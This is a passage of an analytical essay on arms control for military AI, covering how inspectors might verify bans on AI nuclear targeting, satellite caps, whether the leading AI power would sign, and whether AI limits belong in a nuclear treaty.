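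Now suppose the three countries agreed that no AI model would rank nuclear targets. Suppose also that the United States has 500 military computing sites, that five of them break the rule, and that Russian inspectors may visit 20 sites a year, chosen at random. The inspectors would have about an 18 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five in a year. Even then, an operator could delete the model before they entered and copy it back after they left. If the operator left it in place, the inspectors would find a general model that also schedules repairs and summarises reports. Whether it ranks targets depends on the instructions and data it receives, which the United States would not show to Russian inspectors.

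Special hardware might help verify a limit. Daley describes chips that could prove cryptographically how they had been used without revealing the details. A command computer built with such chips might prove that it had run only approved software. The proof would not cover other computers, such as an ordinary laptop in the next room.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that controls on military AI face insurmountable problems of this kind, and suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. Their conclusion is probably too pessimistic about AI as a whole, because some of the hardware that makes AI useful for targeting can be counted, but it seems right about software. The best prospects for software are rules against actions that others would notice, such as trailing a submarine, or rules that a government has little reason to break.

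### Would the country ahead in AI sign?

Pimpale objects that the leading country has no reason to sign, because in his view arms control has worked only when both sides bore similar burdens. Daley accepts that a version of this objection applies to his own proposal, because if a lead in AI could become permanent and decisive, the leader would lose by giving its rival warning.

Current US policy is consistent with this argument. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said American AI laboratories needed to keep their lead, and that week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne. A government trying to reduce its rival's computing power is unlikely to accept an equal cap on its own.

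But Bessent also said that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". An accidental nuclear war would be as bad for the leading country as for any other, so Pimpale's objection is weak against a launch ban or a firebreak. It is strongest against caps on satellites, interceptors and computing power, which the leading country has little reason to accept and several of which are the easiest proposals to verify. Negotiators therefore have to choose between verification and the leading country's agreement, because other countries can't check the rules it might accept.

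A country that is ahead might still accept caps for two reasons. First, its lead may not last. If it shared Gottemoeller's forecast that the nuclear powers will become exposed together, it would want limits before its own submarines became detectable. Daley similarly thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. Second, it can demand something in return. Washington might accept fewer interceptors if China stopped filling its silos. Neither reason would persuade an American president who was confident of staying ahead and did not much mind how many missiles China built.

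### Can a treaty keep up with AI?

A treaty can take years to negotiate, but AI models change every few months, so a list of banned models would be out of date before anyone ratified it. Perry World House replies that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that remain in flux "for years rather than months".

That is persuasive for nuclear command, where armed forces have strong reasons to test new software for a long time. It is less persuasive for targeting, because once an air force has installed a system for sorting intelligence, an update can add functions overnight, and the officers who use it need little retraining. The reply also doesn't help with thresholds for computing power, because companies rather than armed forces determine how quickly AI training becomes more efficient.

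The wording of a rule affects how soon it becomes outdated. "No machine may order a nuclear launch" would mean the same in 2040 as it does today, whatever software was in use. A limit on training runs would need regular revision, perhaps by a standing commission like the one that handled new weapons under New START. Each revision would give opponents another chance to attack the treaty. Daley warns that they can cite every hypothetical way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement, and so demand ever more intrusive inspections.

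### The satellites that check the treaty

A cap on satellites might weaken verification of other limits, because the verification plan by Morić and Korda depends on frequent images from many satellites. *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, in Al Majalla, instead argues for a treaty against interfering with satellites, because a steady flow of data could help leaders resist pressure for unnecessary arms buildups.

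Targeting needs far more satellites than verification, however. Checking that a silo has not been reloaded requires an image about every 12 hours, while tracking a truck-mounted launcher requires one every few minutes. If each satellite passed over a given base once a day, two well-spaced satellites would be enough to check the silo, but seeing the launcher every ten minutes would take 144. A cap of 30 would allow an image about every 48 minutes, which is often enough for verification but too infrequent to follow a launcher through a forest.

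Satellite ownership is the harder problem. A cap on American, Russian and Chinese satellites would not bind Finland, where ICEYE builds radar satellites, and in a crisis Washington could buy images from any friendly company. The treaty would have to limit purchases too, and a purchase is much harder to observe than a satellite. Gottemoeller prefers protecting sensors while promising not to target retaliatory forces. That avoids the ownership problem but brings back the problem of verifying a promise about targets.

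### A separate agreement or clauses in a nuclear treaty?

By late 2026 the United States and China had their own dialogue on AI, separate from the nuclear dialogue announced in Shenzhen, which also included Russia. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and may prevent accidental escalation. She argues that they are not arms control, because they restrain neither country and have no means of verification or enforcement.

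Keeping AI separate from talks on arsenal limits would let Washington and Beijing proceed without settling China's warhead numbers, and a political commitment doesn't need approval from two-thirds of the US Senate. The main disadvantage is that a deal between the two would leave out Russia, which has the largest stockpile of warheads.

A combined treaty would be easier for Beijing to organise than for Washington. The Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department already handles both subjects, AsiaOne reports, while American responsibility for AI is spread among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others.

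Combining the subjects also puts the easier one at risk. Suppose an agreement on AI launch authority has a 40 per cent chance of success by itself and a warhead treaty has a 10 per cent chance. A package that needs both has at most a 10 per cent chance, unless combining them makes governments more willing to accept the warhead limits. An AI clause that nobody could verify would give senators a reason to reject warhead limits that would be largely verifiable by satellite.

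The combination could make governments more willing to agree, though, when the limits are on sensors and interceptors. In the earlier example, the country that wanted 20 missiles to survive an attack had to double its arsenal when the share its rival could destroy rose from 80 to 90 per cent. If a cap on satellites kept that share at 80 per cent, the country could accept a ceiling of 100 missiles that it would otherwise have to refuse. Because the satellite cap and the missile ceiling would depend on each other, it makes sense to negotiate them together.

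Firebreaks, a ban on automated launch, and a rule against autonomous cyberattacks on command systems have no such connection to the size of an arsenal, so the three governments could agree on all of them even if their warhead talks made no progress. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they could at least put into writing what Bessent described on television.
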